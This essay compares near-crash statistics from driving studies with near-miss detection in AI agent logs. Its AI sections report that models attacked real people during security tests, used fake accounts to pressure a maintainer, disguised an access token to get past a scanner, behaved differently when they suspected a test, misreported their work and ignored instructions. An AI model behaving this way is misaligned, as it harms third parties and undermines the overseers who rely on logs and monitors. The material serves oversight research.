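Pooling treats a car that stops a hand's width from a bumper the same as one that stops two metres short. Another approach takes into account how close each event came to a collision. If near-crashes and crashes arise from the same process, the closest near-crashes should help predict crashes.

Extreme-value statistics can test this. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record of high water. A driving researcher can take the smallest time-to-collision in each event, where zero means contact, and estimate how often it would reach zero.

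A common method is to choose a threshold and fit a curve to the events beyond it. If y is how far an event went past the threshold, the proportion of these events that go at least that far is:

(1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ controls how quickly events become rarer as they get worse, and ξ controls the shape of the tail. For example, a study might record 400 near-crashes with a time-to-collision below one second, with σ equal to 0.3 seconds. A crash is an event in which time-to-collision falls the full second from that threshold to zero.

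| Shape, ξ | Proportion reaching contact | Crashes expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the limit of the formula) | 3.6% | 14 |
| −0.2 | 0.4% | 1.6 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

With the last shape, the curve ends a quarter of a second before contact, so these near-crashes would never turn into crashes. If the study had recorded 14 crashes anyway, they would probably have come from a different process, such as drivers who never looked up. The forecast is also sensitive to the curve's shape, since a small change takes it from 14 crashes to none.

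In *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson and Rootzén (2014) developed two methods based on extreme-value statistics and applied them to the 100-Car data. With both methods, they found a "severe discrepancy" between crashes into a vehicle ahead and near-crashes of the same type. This is a serious problem for pooling crashes with near-crashes, because half of all the near-crashes were conflicts with a vehicle ahead.

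The near-crashes may be no less useful than the crashes. Jonasson and Rootzén conclude that, for this type of conflict, the study's crashes had little relevance for improving safety. The crashes' low severity may help explain this. Six of the 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead were at Level IV. Dingus and colleagues report that these crashes were most frequent at speeds up to 20 miles per hour, while near-crashes were most frequent at 21 to 40. We may learn more about serious collisions from a near-crash at 40 miles per hour than from a low-speed bump in a queue.

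### Rating how serious a near-crash was

Extreme-value methods need a good measure of closeness to a crash, and a single number may not be enough. Stopping half a second short of a parked car at walking pace is less serious than missing a cyclist by a full second at 50 miles per hour.

In *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, McClafferty and Walker (2024) had reviewers rate the severity of near-crashes on a four-level scale, from lower to critical. Reviewers use the approach speed, the time-to-collision and the type of conflict to judge how soon the collision would have happened and how bad it would probably have been. They can raise the rating if the other party was especially heavy or vulnerable.

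Reviewers can't judge how serious a near-crash was from damage or injuries, because there are none. The force of the manoeuvre is also an unreliable guide, because people often brake or swerve harder than they need to. McClafferty and Walker began with 76 near-crashes and minimal guidance, then revised the instructions over several rounds. They report that reference materials and training made reviewers' ratings more consistent.

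*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) uses manual severity ratings of 2,000 SHRP2 near-crashes to test whether some are better surrogates than others. The researchers compared the near-crashes with crashes at SHRP2's four severity levels, and with baseline driving to see whether the milder near-crashes were more like ordinary trips. They also used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to find which recorded factors predicted each kind of event.

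They conclude that near-crashes are a "practical and validated alternative" for studying crash risk for events of high and moderate severity, and leave the most extreme crashes to future research. This supports sorting near-crashes before using them more than it supports pooling them all. It also partly answers Knipling's complaint that nobody had checked these events against crashes of a defined severity.

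SHRP2 cannot show whether near-crashes represent fatal crashes, because the insurance institute found no fatal crashes in its analysis of the data. Other evidence suggests that the two differ. Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite an American estimate that drivers were drowsy in 3 percent of crashes without injuries, 8 percent of those with injuries and 15 percent of fatal ones. They also cite an Australian study in which 66 percent of fatal crashes involved extreme or illegal behaviour, compared with 18 percent of non-fatal ones. A near-crash study of ordinary volunteers may include very little of this behaviour.

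### Uses that the evidence supports

Near-crashes are most convincing as stand-ins when researchers compare them with a narrowly defined type of crash. Knipling accepts that hard braking could serve as a model for collisions with a vehicle ahead in traffic. Guo and colleagues hoped that a larger study would find a constant ratio of near-crashes to crashes within each type.

Dividing events by type does not guarantee a constant ratio of near-crashes to crashes. In the 100-Car study's conflicts with a vehicle ahead, there were 42 near-crashes per crash on dry roads and fewer than seven on wet, icy or snowy ones. Researchers would still have to check whether the ratio changes with the factor they were studying.

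Near-crashes also help identify dangers worth studying further. If a behaviour is much more common before near-crashes than in ordinary driving, it is probably dangerous. But a weak association does not show that something is safe. The pooled estimate for bad weather was only 1.1, perhaps because bad weather makes conflicts harder to escape without making them much more frequent.

Near-crashes can also help identify risky drivers. In a study of 234 drivers, Guo and colleagues found that each additional near-crash was associated with a 23 percent higher expected number of crashes. Their model did not adjust for mileage, even though many of these drivers had only borrowed the cars occasionally. Some of the association must exist because people who drive more have more events of every kind. Knipling accepts using near-crashes to identify risky drivers, but warns that a single trait, such as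 a tendency to speed, could explain most of the link even if crashes and near-crashes have different causes.

Near-crashes are better than crashes for learning how people avoid crashes. In the 377 near-crashes with a vehicle ahead, drivers braked without steering in 260 and braked while steering in 108. Engineers who design automatic braking or driver training can use these successful manoeuvres, which a crash database would not contain.

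### Uses that it does not support

Near-crash counts predict the number of serious crashes poorly. A ratio of near-crashes to crashes from one study may not apply to another that used different triggers, and an average ratio hides the differences between types of crash. The 100-Car Study recorded 27 near-crashes but no crashes with oncoming traffic, which provides almost no basis for estimating how often head-on collisions occur.

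A fall in near-crashes also isn't enough to show that a safety measure works. Suppose a warning system prevents half of the near-crashes with slowing vehicles but has no effect on conflicts with stopped ones. In the smaller set of 268 near-crashes with a vehicle ahead, it would prevent 74, or 28 percent, but all 13 crashes would still happen.

Researchers can correct for some differences by weighting events, as Knipling recommends. To match the mix of crashes in the 100-Car Study, they would count each single-vehicle near-crash as about 5.5 events and each near-crash with a vehicle ahead as 0.44. For serious crashes, the weights would have to come from an outside source, such as a national crash database.

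Weighting near-crashes can correct the mix of types, but it can't make up for a type of crash that has no matching near-crashes. Three of the 100-Car crashes happened while the driver was reversing, and the study found no near-crashes of that kind. Guo and colleagues explain that near-crashes are hard to identify at such low speeds.

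## What a continuous record of an AI agent contains, and whether recording changes its behaviour

Researchers can study near-crashes only because the cars recorded the seconds before them. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to that recording is the *agent log*, a time-ordered record of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to tell customers that their orders will be late. The log begins with the standing instructions from the company that built the agent, followed by the owner's request. The model writes some reasoning, then calls a tool that searches the order database. The log holds the exact search, the 40 names that came back and the time of each step. The agent then sends 40 emails, and the mail server returns a message accepting each one.

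The table compares such a log with the recorder in the 100-Car Study.

| Car recorder | Agent log | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the road | Files, web pages, messages and tool results that the model received | Holds the exact text, but nothing that the agent never opened |
| Video of the driver's face and hands | Written reasoning, where available, and other outputs | The reasoning may not reflect what produced the action |
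| Speed, braking and turning | Tool calls, error messages and timestamps | No common scale of force, such as g |
| Radar distance to other vehicles | None | No direct measure of how close an action came to causing harm |
| GPS position | The account, computer or website in use | A simulated website can look like the real one |
| Driver's button | Users' interruptions, corrections and complaints | Users also interrupt for other reasons |

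An agent's log has no equivalent of the car's radar, which is a serious gap. The same command can delete a temporary file or the only copy of a customer's records, and the log may not show which. The log also has no equivalent of the driver's gaze. It can show everything the model received, but not which parts affected what it did next.

Unlike a car recording, an agent log lets researchers restart the model from a chosen point, change one piece of information and see whether it acts differently.

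### What happened outside the log

The mail server's replies do not show whether the customers read the emails, or whether half of them had already received their orders. To find out what an agent changed, researchers also need records from the systems it acted on, such as copies of a database from before and after the run.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered a serious incident through a record of this kind. In July 2026 it was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise that involved retrieving hidden data from a simulated network. The tests ran with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of the research systems, then found that agents had acted against real people and organisations.

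Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

Even the instructions in a log can be wrong about the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A reviewer with only the log might have believed the instructions too.

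### What written reasoning is worth

Many current models write out reasoning before they act. This reasoning may leave out or misstate what led to an action, even though it looks like the best part of the log for explaining that action.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in AISI's report on the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), by restarting the model shortly before its attack. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks software replaces earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

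After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped most of the attacks, though three of 25 runs still included one. Asking a model what it thinks of an action is therefore a poor way to predict whether the model will take that action.

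During the attacks, Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. All of these justifications favoured the conclusion that would let the task continue, so the researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning.

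The researchers knew that the maintainer was real, which may have made arguments that the maintainer was not real look weaker than they were. The 100-Car reviewers had a similar problem because they judged glances in clips they knew ended in a crash. But hindsight does not easily explain why Mythos 5 did worse than the other models, since the researchers applied the same list to all of them.

The reasoning can also mislead whoever checks the log. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify it. Other logs may contain no relevant reasoning. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

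Some monitoring systems therefore use information that an ordinary log leaves out. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose first layer is a set of activation probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity. The later layers are, in order, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

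### Large studies of ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined agent use from late 2025 to early 2026. It used two sources, and each lacked something that a naturalistic driving study has.

The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. The sample covered thousands of customers, but the researchers could not reliably link separate calls into sessions. A driving study would have the same problem if it recorded a million separate moments from many cars and researchers could not reliably tell which came from the same trip.

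Claude estimated that 0.8 percent of these actions (about 8,000 in the sample) were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It is impossible to tell how many agents took them. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls would have about a 55 percent chance of taking at least one. If they came mostly from a few products that send email, most agents would take none.

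The sampling also gives more weight to agents that take many steps. Suppose 10 coding jobs use 90 tool calls each and 90 other jobs use 10 each. Coding would then make up 10 percent of the jobs but half of the calls. This effect probably explains part of why software engineering accounted for nearly half of the real sample.

Eighty percent of the calls appeared to come from agents with some kind of safeguard, and 73 percent appeared to have some human involvement. These figures are probably too high, because checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But a customer may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The researchers also could not tell whether the financial trades in the data were real, and they believe many apparent data thefts were security tests.

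The second source was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Half of the agent's turns, measured from when it started work to when it stopped, lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026.

Experienced users let the agent work without approving each action in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. The interruptions could also reflect harder tasks.

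An interruption is no more reliable as a sign of trouble than a press of the driver's button. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing information or a correction, 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent came because the user already had enough help. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which a model reads users' responses to find failures that nobody had thought to test for. The method should work best for failures that users notice, since a user who never learns that an agent emailed the wrong customer will not complain.

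Use inside an AI company can also reveal problems that pre-release tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

### Models that suspect a test

Drivers in the 100-Car Study knew about the cameras and appeared to relax within about an hour. An agent often has no such adjustment period, because many models start each task with no memory of earlier ones. Software outside the model can also store the log without any sign of it appearing in the model's input.

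The observer effect for models comes mainly from the situation, because a model may infer from an odd scenario or a strangely behaving website that it is being tested. This can bias a test in either direction. A model that suspects a test may be more careful than usual, but if it thinks the people and systems are simulated, it may do things that it would not do to real ones.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both effects in a second experiment, with eight models and 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the reasons it wrote when it did not go through with such an attack. The Claude models in the table come from Anthropic and the GPT models from OpenAI.

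| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason written for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Not permitted, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not permitted, or harmful |
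| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might have attacked if attacking had been easier. Opus 4.8's score may be too low because it often ran out of room for more text before the exercise ended.

Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs, although it identified the purpose of the run 45 percent of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The researchers cannot tell how much of the fall in attacks came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

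A rough calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5:

0.3 percent = 60 percent × share of tests not recognised

Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise 99.5 percent of the tests. That is possible, especially if it did not always write down its suspicion. If it recognised fewer, something else about its behaviour must also have changed.

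Among OpenAI's models, the rate of attempted deliveries rose instead, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. In 89 percent of runs, Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for Sol. Astra was right, so its 32 percent may overstate how often it would attempt a delivery with real tools. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously even when a model has written that it is in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 wrote that a real person was part of a simulation.

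Test awareness had already complicated earlier results. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, used 26 tests for covert actions, in which a model secretly does something it should not. Training reduced the rate of these actions from 13.0 to 0.4 percent in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. But the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent for o4-mini.

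The researchers think growing awareness of being tested caused part of the improvement. For o3, written awareness rose by only 2.2 percentage points while covert actions fell by 12.6, so awareness cannot explain most of the fall unless the model often recognised tests without writing that it had. For o4-mini, awareness could account for up to 4.6 points of the 8.4-point fall.

Anthropic has tested the effect more directly by suppressing a pattern of internal activity linked to test awareness in one of its models. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved moderately more. Suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects. This is better evidence that awareness changes behaviour than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

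### How far ordinary use solves the problem

A log from a company's agent in ordinary use records what it did with real files and real customers. Because the situation isn't invented, many of the clues that could reveal a test to the model are absent.

Researchers can get some of this realism before they release a model. In a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation, they take the opening of a real conversation and have the new model write the next response. OpenAI reports that the realistic context seems to reduce test awareness considerably. For agents, though, researchers still have to simulate the results of any new tool calls, and the model may notice that those results are simulated.

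A model may also treat real surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5 had access to the real internet when it called the people it was attacking "personas", and Järviniemi and colleagues report that some models write that they are in a simulation even in deployment. Logs of ordinary use will therefore include some behaviour based on a model's mistaken belief that it is being tested.

A behaviour may also be too rare to appear in the record. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would appear about four times in that sample. A dangerous action that requires an unusual opportunity might not appear at all, whereas testers can create that opportunity hundreds of times.

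Comparing models has the same weakness as comparing drivers. If users give a newer model harder tasks and more freedom, it may make more mistakes per session even if it is more reliable. As in the 100-Car Study, researchers cannot compare recorded behaviour with unrecorded behaviour. They can check whether a model writes about being watched and whether it then acts differently, but it may not write down everything that affects it.

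### How long to keep the logs

Anthropic found one of its four incidents only because it still had the transcripts. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the model also had internet access. In August 2026 it found an incident from January in that set. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

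The January incident was discovered more than six months after it happened. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so a company that deleted its logs at that minimum would have lost the evidence.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. For most systems the article does not specify exactly what to record, so an event log may hold much less than a full agent log. Whether the duty applies depends on what a system is for, rather than on how long it works unsupervised. An agent that screens job applications would normally count as high-risk, but one that writes ordinary software probably would not.

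These duties do not yet apply in full. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 regulation moved the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028.

### Privacy and the loss of detail

EU data protection law, by contrast, requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. Agent logs can contain a lot of this data. In the shop example, the log holds the names and email addresses of 40 customers who may not know that the owner uses an agent. An agent that sorts someone's inbox may log private messages from everyone who has written to that person.

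The 100-Car team protected passengers' privacy by pointing the cameras away from them. Protecting third parties is harder when recording an agent, because the agent may have been acting on a third party's message. Removing the message protects the sender but can make the agent's action impossible to understand.

Anthropic's studies of ordinary use rely on automated summaries instead. In the study of autonomy, Claude read each tool call in context and estimated attributes such as its risk and whether a human was involved. Software then grouped similar actions, and the researchers saw descriptions and averages for each group. They excluded groups with too few tool calls or customers, since describing a very small group could reveal who was in it.

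This lets the researchers study a million actions without staff reading customers' data. But unlike the 100-Car team, who could always go back to the video, they cannot look at a surprising case and decide whether Claude misread it. They checked the classifications against internal data where possible.

The minimum group size is an even bigger problem when looking for rare events. If the software drops every group with fewer than 50 customers, a failure that affects only 30 customers would disappear from the results, even if it happened thousands of times. Averages can also hide rare events. If one action in a group of 1,000 has a risk score of 10 and the rest score 1, the group's average is 1.009.

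For serious incidents, a few people can read the full log under restrictions, much as researchers can watch SHRP2's face video only in a secure enclave. In the July investigation, AISI and Anthropic let a small number of staff at both organisations read the complete transcripts and gave a larger group versions with the sensitive information removed. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation. This preserves the detail in the cases people examine, but a person or an automated system must first pick those cases out of the millions of ordinary ones.

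## Finding and counting near-misses in agent logs

Hard braking leaves a spike in a car's sensor data, which researchers can use to find near-crashes. They need other triggers for AI agent logs, because a near-miss such as almost deleting the wrong database appears as a line of text that looks much like the lines around it.

An *agent near-miss* is an action that would have caused harm but was blocked, reversed or corrected, or was harmless only by luck. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) models the investigation of agent failures on aviation and healthcare, because their reporting systems cover near-misses as well as accidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting AI security incidents, also calls near-misses a valuable source of learning. Using triggers, baseline epochs and odds ratios to study near-misses in agents is an extrapolation from driving research, not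 an established method.

### What could play the part of hard braking?

The table lists six possible triggers.

| Trigger | What it catches | Ordinary work that sets it off | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refused permission | Risky actions that a person or an automated check stopped | Safe but unusual commands | Risky actions that somebody approved |
| A user's interruption | Errors that the user saw happening | Slow work or a change of plan | Errors made while nobody was watching |
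| An action undone | Changes that somebody regretted | Experiments and matters of taste | Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email |
| Repeated failed attempts | An agent trying to get past a barrier | Debugging | A harmful action that works first time |
| An agent correcting itself | Errors that the agent noticed | Mistyped commands and wrong file names | Errors that the agent never noticed |
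| A destructive command that a backup, a rule or luck made harmless | Some of the closest calls | Deleting temporary files | Harm from commands that look routine |

Some refusals mark serious events. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. In one long session inside the company, the check stopped an agent that had tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods (small units of a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

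Most refusals are probably less dramatic. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its own check blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews.

Refusals by people are a much weaker trigger, because users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one request for a clearly dangerous command. They refused 13.6 percent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful than ordinary users.

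User reactions have the opposite problem because they are so common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts, so a trigger based on any complaint would mark nearly half of the data.

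Discarded work is almost as common. Only 59 percent of the code agents wrote in these sessions ended up in the version users saved to the project, and users dropped about 30 percent outright. A user who fixes a file by hand without telling the agent may leave no trace in the agent's log.

Repeated failures are more informative when the agent eventually succeeds. OpenAI describes a model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner would not recognise it. A trigger could flag a blocked attempt followed by success at the same goal. Searching single actions might miss this, since each step could look acceptable on its own.

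Self-corrections in agent logs mostly follow small slips, because error messages make these easy to notice. Reviewers would also have to check that a correction worked. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving coding agents, examined a sample of runs that never recovered. In 37 percent of them, the agent had ignored instructions to change course.

When a near-miss is avoided by luck, the log may contain no reaction to detect. In another case from OpenAI, every command on a machine had stopped responding, and the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. That command timed out before it ran. Nobody had refused or undone it, so a trigger would have to recognise the command itself.

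### Errors that nothing marks

Most of these triggers depend on somebody reacting, which is their biggest weakness. The driving studies had the same problem, since many of the drivers who crashed had not reacted.

If the shop owner's agent emailed the wrong 40 customers and reported success, none of the six triggers would mark that part of the log.

Serious incidents can look uneventful while they are happening. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 reports of agent incidents, 72 of which met its criteria and involved real-world harm. In 62 of the 72, there was no attacker, and the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard. In one case, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The researchers rebuilt the incident as a project whose tests used the live database, so the agent could destroy the data just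 by running them.

Evidence from chatbots also suggests that users react to only a minority of failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a model to label 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 63 percent of them as containing a failure, and in 79 percent of those failures the user gave no sign of a problem. That share was 50 percent in conversations where the user wrote more than once. Newer models failed less often on a sample of the same questions, but most of their failures were still invisible.

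These figures are uncertain because they depend on a model's judgment. Two models' labels of which conversations had failed agreed well (kappa 0.84) only when both models worked from the same summary of signals. Kappa was 0.62 when they worked from the conversations themselves.

Researchers could add triggers that don't require a reaction, such as flagging every irreversible action, or every claim that tests had passed when the log shows no test being run. They could also check whether restrictions are passed on when one agent hands work to another. *MasDrift* (2026), a test of whether teams of agents keep to their restrictions, recorded 733 runs in which agents based on the model Qwen lost a restriction. In 95 percent of these runs, the restriction disappeared at the first handover. A trigger could detect the missing restriction before any agent did something forbidden.

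### Can models review the marked segments?

Reviewing logs by hand is slow, so most large studies use models. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions, some of them from SWE-chat. A model searched for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and found 29,896. In a second pass, it rejected 46 percent of these because the log did not support them. Two experts then checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and accepted 93 percent of those they checked.

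In 38 percent of the episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23 percent it had misreported its own work. But the researchers counted an episode only if the developer objected, so the study can't show how many errors went unnoticed.

The model was worst at judging severity, which is essential for identifying near-misses. It labelled 90.5 percent of episodes as only a loss of effort or trust, 8.4 percent as damage that was easy to reverse, and just 11 episodes as damage that was hard to reverse. On a sample of 100, it matched the experts' agreed severity label only 64 percent of the time. If it gave about 90 of the 100 the "effort or trust" label, the experts must have chosen a different label for at least 26 of those. The two experts had agreed with each other on only 71 percent, so part of the model's difficulty comes from the task itself.

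*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used a model to search the logs of agents taking standard tests, then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. It found actions that would have been disastrous in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Because the hand check covered only flagged logs, it could reveal false alarms but not errors in logs the model hadn't flagged.

According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged every interaction that employees had reported and found others too. Over five months it reviewed tens of millions of internal coding runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests, and it raised none at the highest level. The match with employee reports is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so it doesn't show how many problems both they and the system missed.

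### From 100,000 segments to an odds ratio

A study modelled on the driving research would keep full logs and set its triggers afterwards, starting with loose ones. A model would read every segment the triggers marked. People would read the segments it accepted and a sample of those it rejected. Two people would read some of the same segments so that the researchers could calculate kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers. Reviewers would not know which condition the researchers were studying.

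The numbers in this example are invented. A company divides its logs into 100,000 segments of 20 actions each. To find out whether near-misses are more common in very long sessions, it compares segments that start more than four hours into a session with all the others. It has some reason to expect a difference, because OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs.

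The triggers mark 6,000 segments, and reviewers confirm a near-miss in 300 of them. The researchers also draw 2,000 segments at random from the full 100,000, whether marked or not. Reviewers judge these in the same way. Of the 2,000, 1,880 are unmarked, and four of those contain a near-miss:

4 ÷ 1,880 × 94,000 unmarked segments = 200 missed near-misses

The triggers therefore found about 300 of 500 near-misses, or 60 percent. The estimate that they missed about 200 is based on only four cases, so the true number missed could be anywhere from about 55 to 510.

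The same random sample shows how much of the agent's work takes place late in long sessions.

| | More than four hours in | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Near-misses found by the triggers | 60 | 240 |
| Baseline segments | 200 | 1,800 |

(60 × 1,800) ÷ (240 × 200) = 2.25

Near-misses appear to be about twice as common after four hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 3.1 if the segments are independent.

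The result is only valid if the triggers work equally well early and late. Suppose the company had relied on users' refusals, and its users behaved like Anthropic's testers, refusing 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and 5 percent later. The odds ratio would then be:

2.25 × 5 ÷ 17 = 0.66

If user refusals were the trigger for finding near-misses, long sessions would look safer than short ones because tired or hurried users had stopped refusing things. The automated check blocked about the same share throughout a session, so it would be a better trigger for comparing long and short sessions.

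Users may also save their hardest tasks for long sessions. To account for this, the company could compare early and late segments from the same user on similar tasks, much as the case-crossover studies compared drivers with themselves.

A comparison by Anthropic shows why the baseline is necessary. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Anthropic concludes that the automated check leads to fewer harmful actions. But the same percentages could arise if both groups had six harmful sessions in every 10,000, and the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, including all the harmful ones. A random sample of all sessions would help show whether the rates of harm differ.

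### Where the comparison with driving weakens

The 100-Car Study recorded 241 people, each with their own habits. A thousand sessions of one model are more like a thousand trips by the same driver, because a weakness in the model can affect every session. Sessions on the same project are also related. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a misalignment episode, the next session on that project had a 52 percent chance of containing one, compared with 34 percent after a session without one.

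If this dependence cut the invented sample's effective size to a quarter of its actual size, the interval around 2.25 would widen to about 1.2 to 4.3. More sessions would narrow it, but the result would still apply to only one model.

That model may soon be out of date. Between February 2025 and April 2026, misalignment episodes per user message fell, while broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of them. People's habits also changed. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the share of sessions in which agents wrote almost all of the saved code rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent in eight months. The triggers can change too. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for many users. Those users no longer had to approve each action, so a later fall in their refusals would not mean that the agent had become safer.

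Agent studies also have no agreed unit of exposure like the mile. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of GitHub Copilot use with 3.2 million users, 13 million sessions, 761 million model calls (about 59 per session) and 95 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. If a new model needed half as many calls for the same job and made the same number of errors, its error rate per call would double even though its error rate per job stayed the same.

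The choice of unit makes a large difference in Tang and colleagues' data. Agents built into a code editor had 2.6 times as many misalignment episodes per user message as agents run from a terminal. Terminal sessions tended to be longer, so the published percentages imply only about 1.3 times as many episodes per session for the editor agents.

Perhaps the hardest problem is checking whether near-misses predict serious harm, because researchers have few recorded harms to compare them with. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 public records, and the agent itself took the harmful or risky action in 380 of them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) began with 3,754 records from two public databases and found 979 that might involve agents. These collections can help researchers learn how agents fail, but they don't show how many similar sessions ended without trouble.

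Early evidence suggests that mild and serious events differ. In Tang and colleagues' study, only 3 percent of the easily reversed damage affected something outside the project, such as an online service, compared with five of the 11 cases that were hard to reverse. If a study pooled all the damage, most of its cases would be broken code.

*MasDrift* gives another reason for caution. It counts a near-miss when an agent has lost a restriction but not yet broken it, which is more like a driver looking away than braking hard. Across 40 combinations of models and team structures, losing restrictions was slightly less common where forbidden actions were more common, with a correlation of −0.26. That could be chance, but a strong positive relationship looks unlikely. With one model, at least a third of runs were near-misses in every team structure, yet forbidden actions never exceeded 1.5 percent.

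### Cheating that spreads between agents

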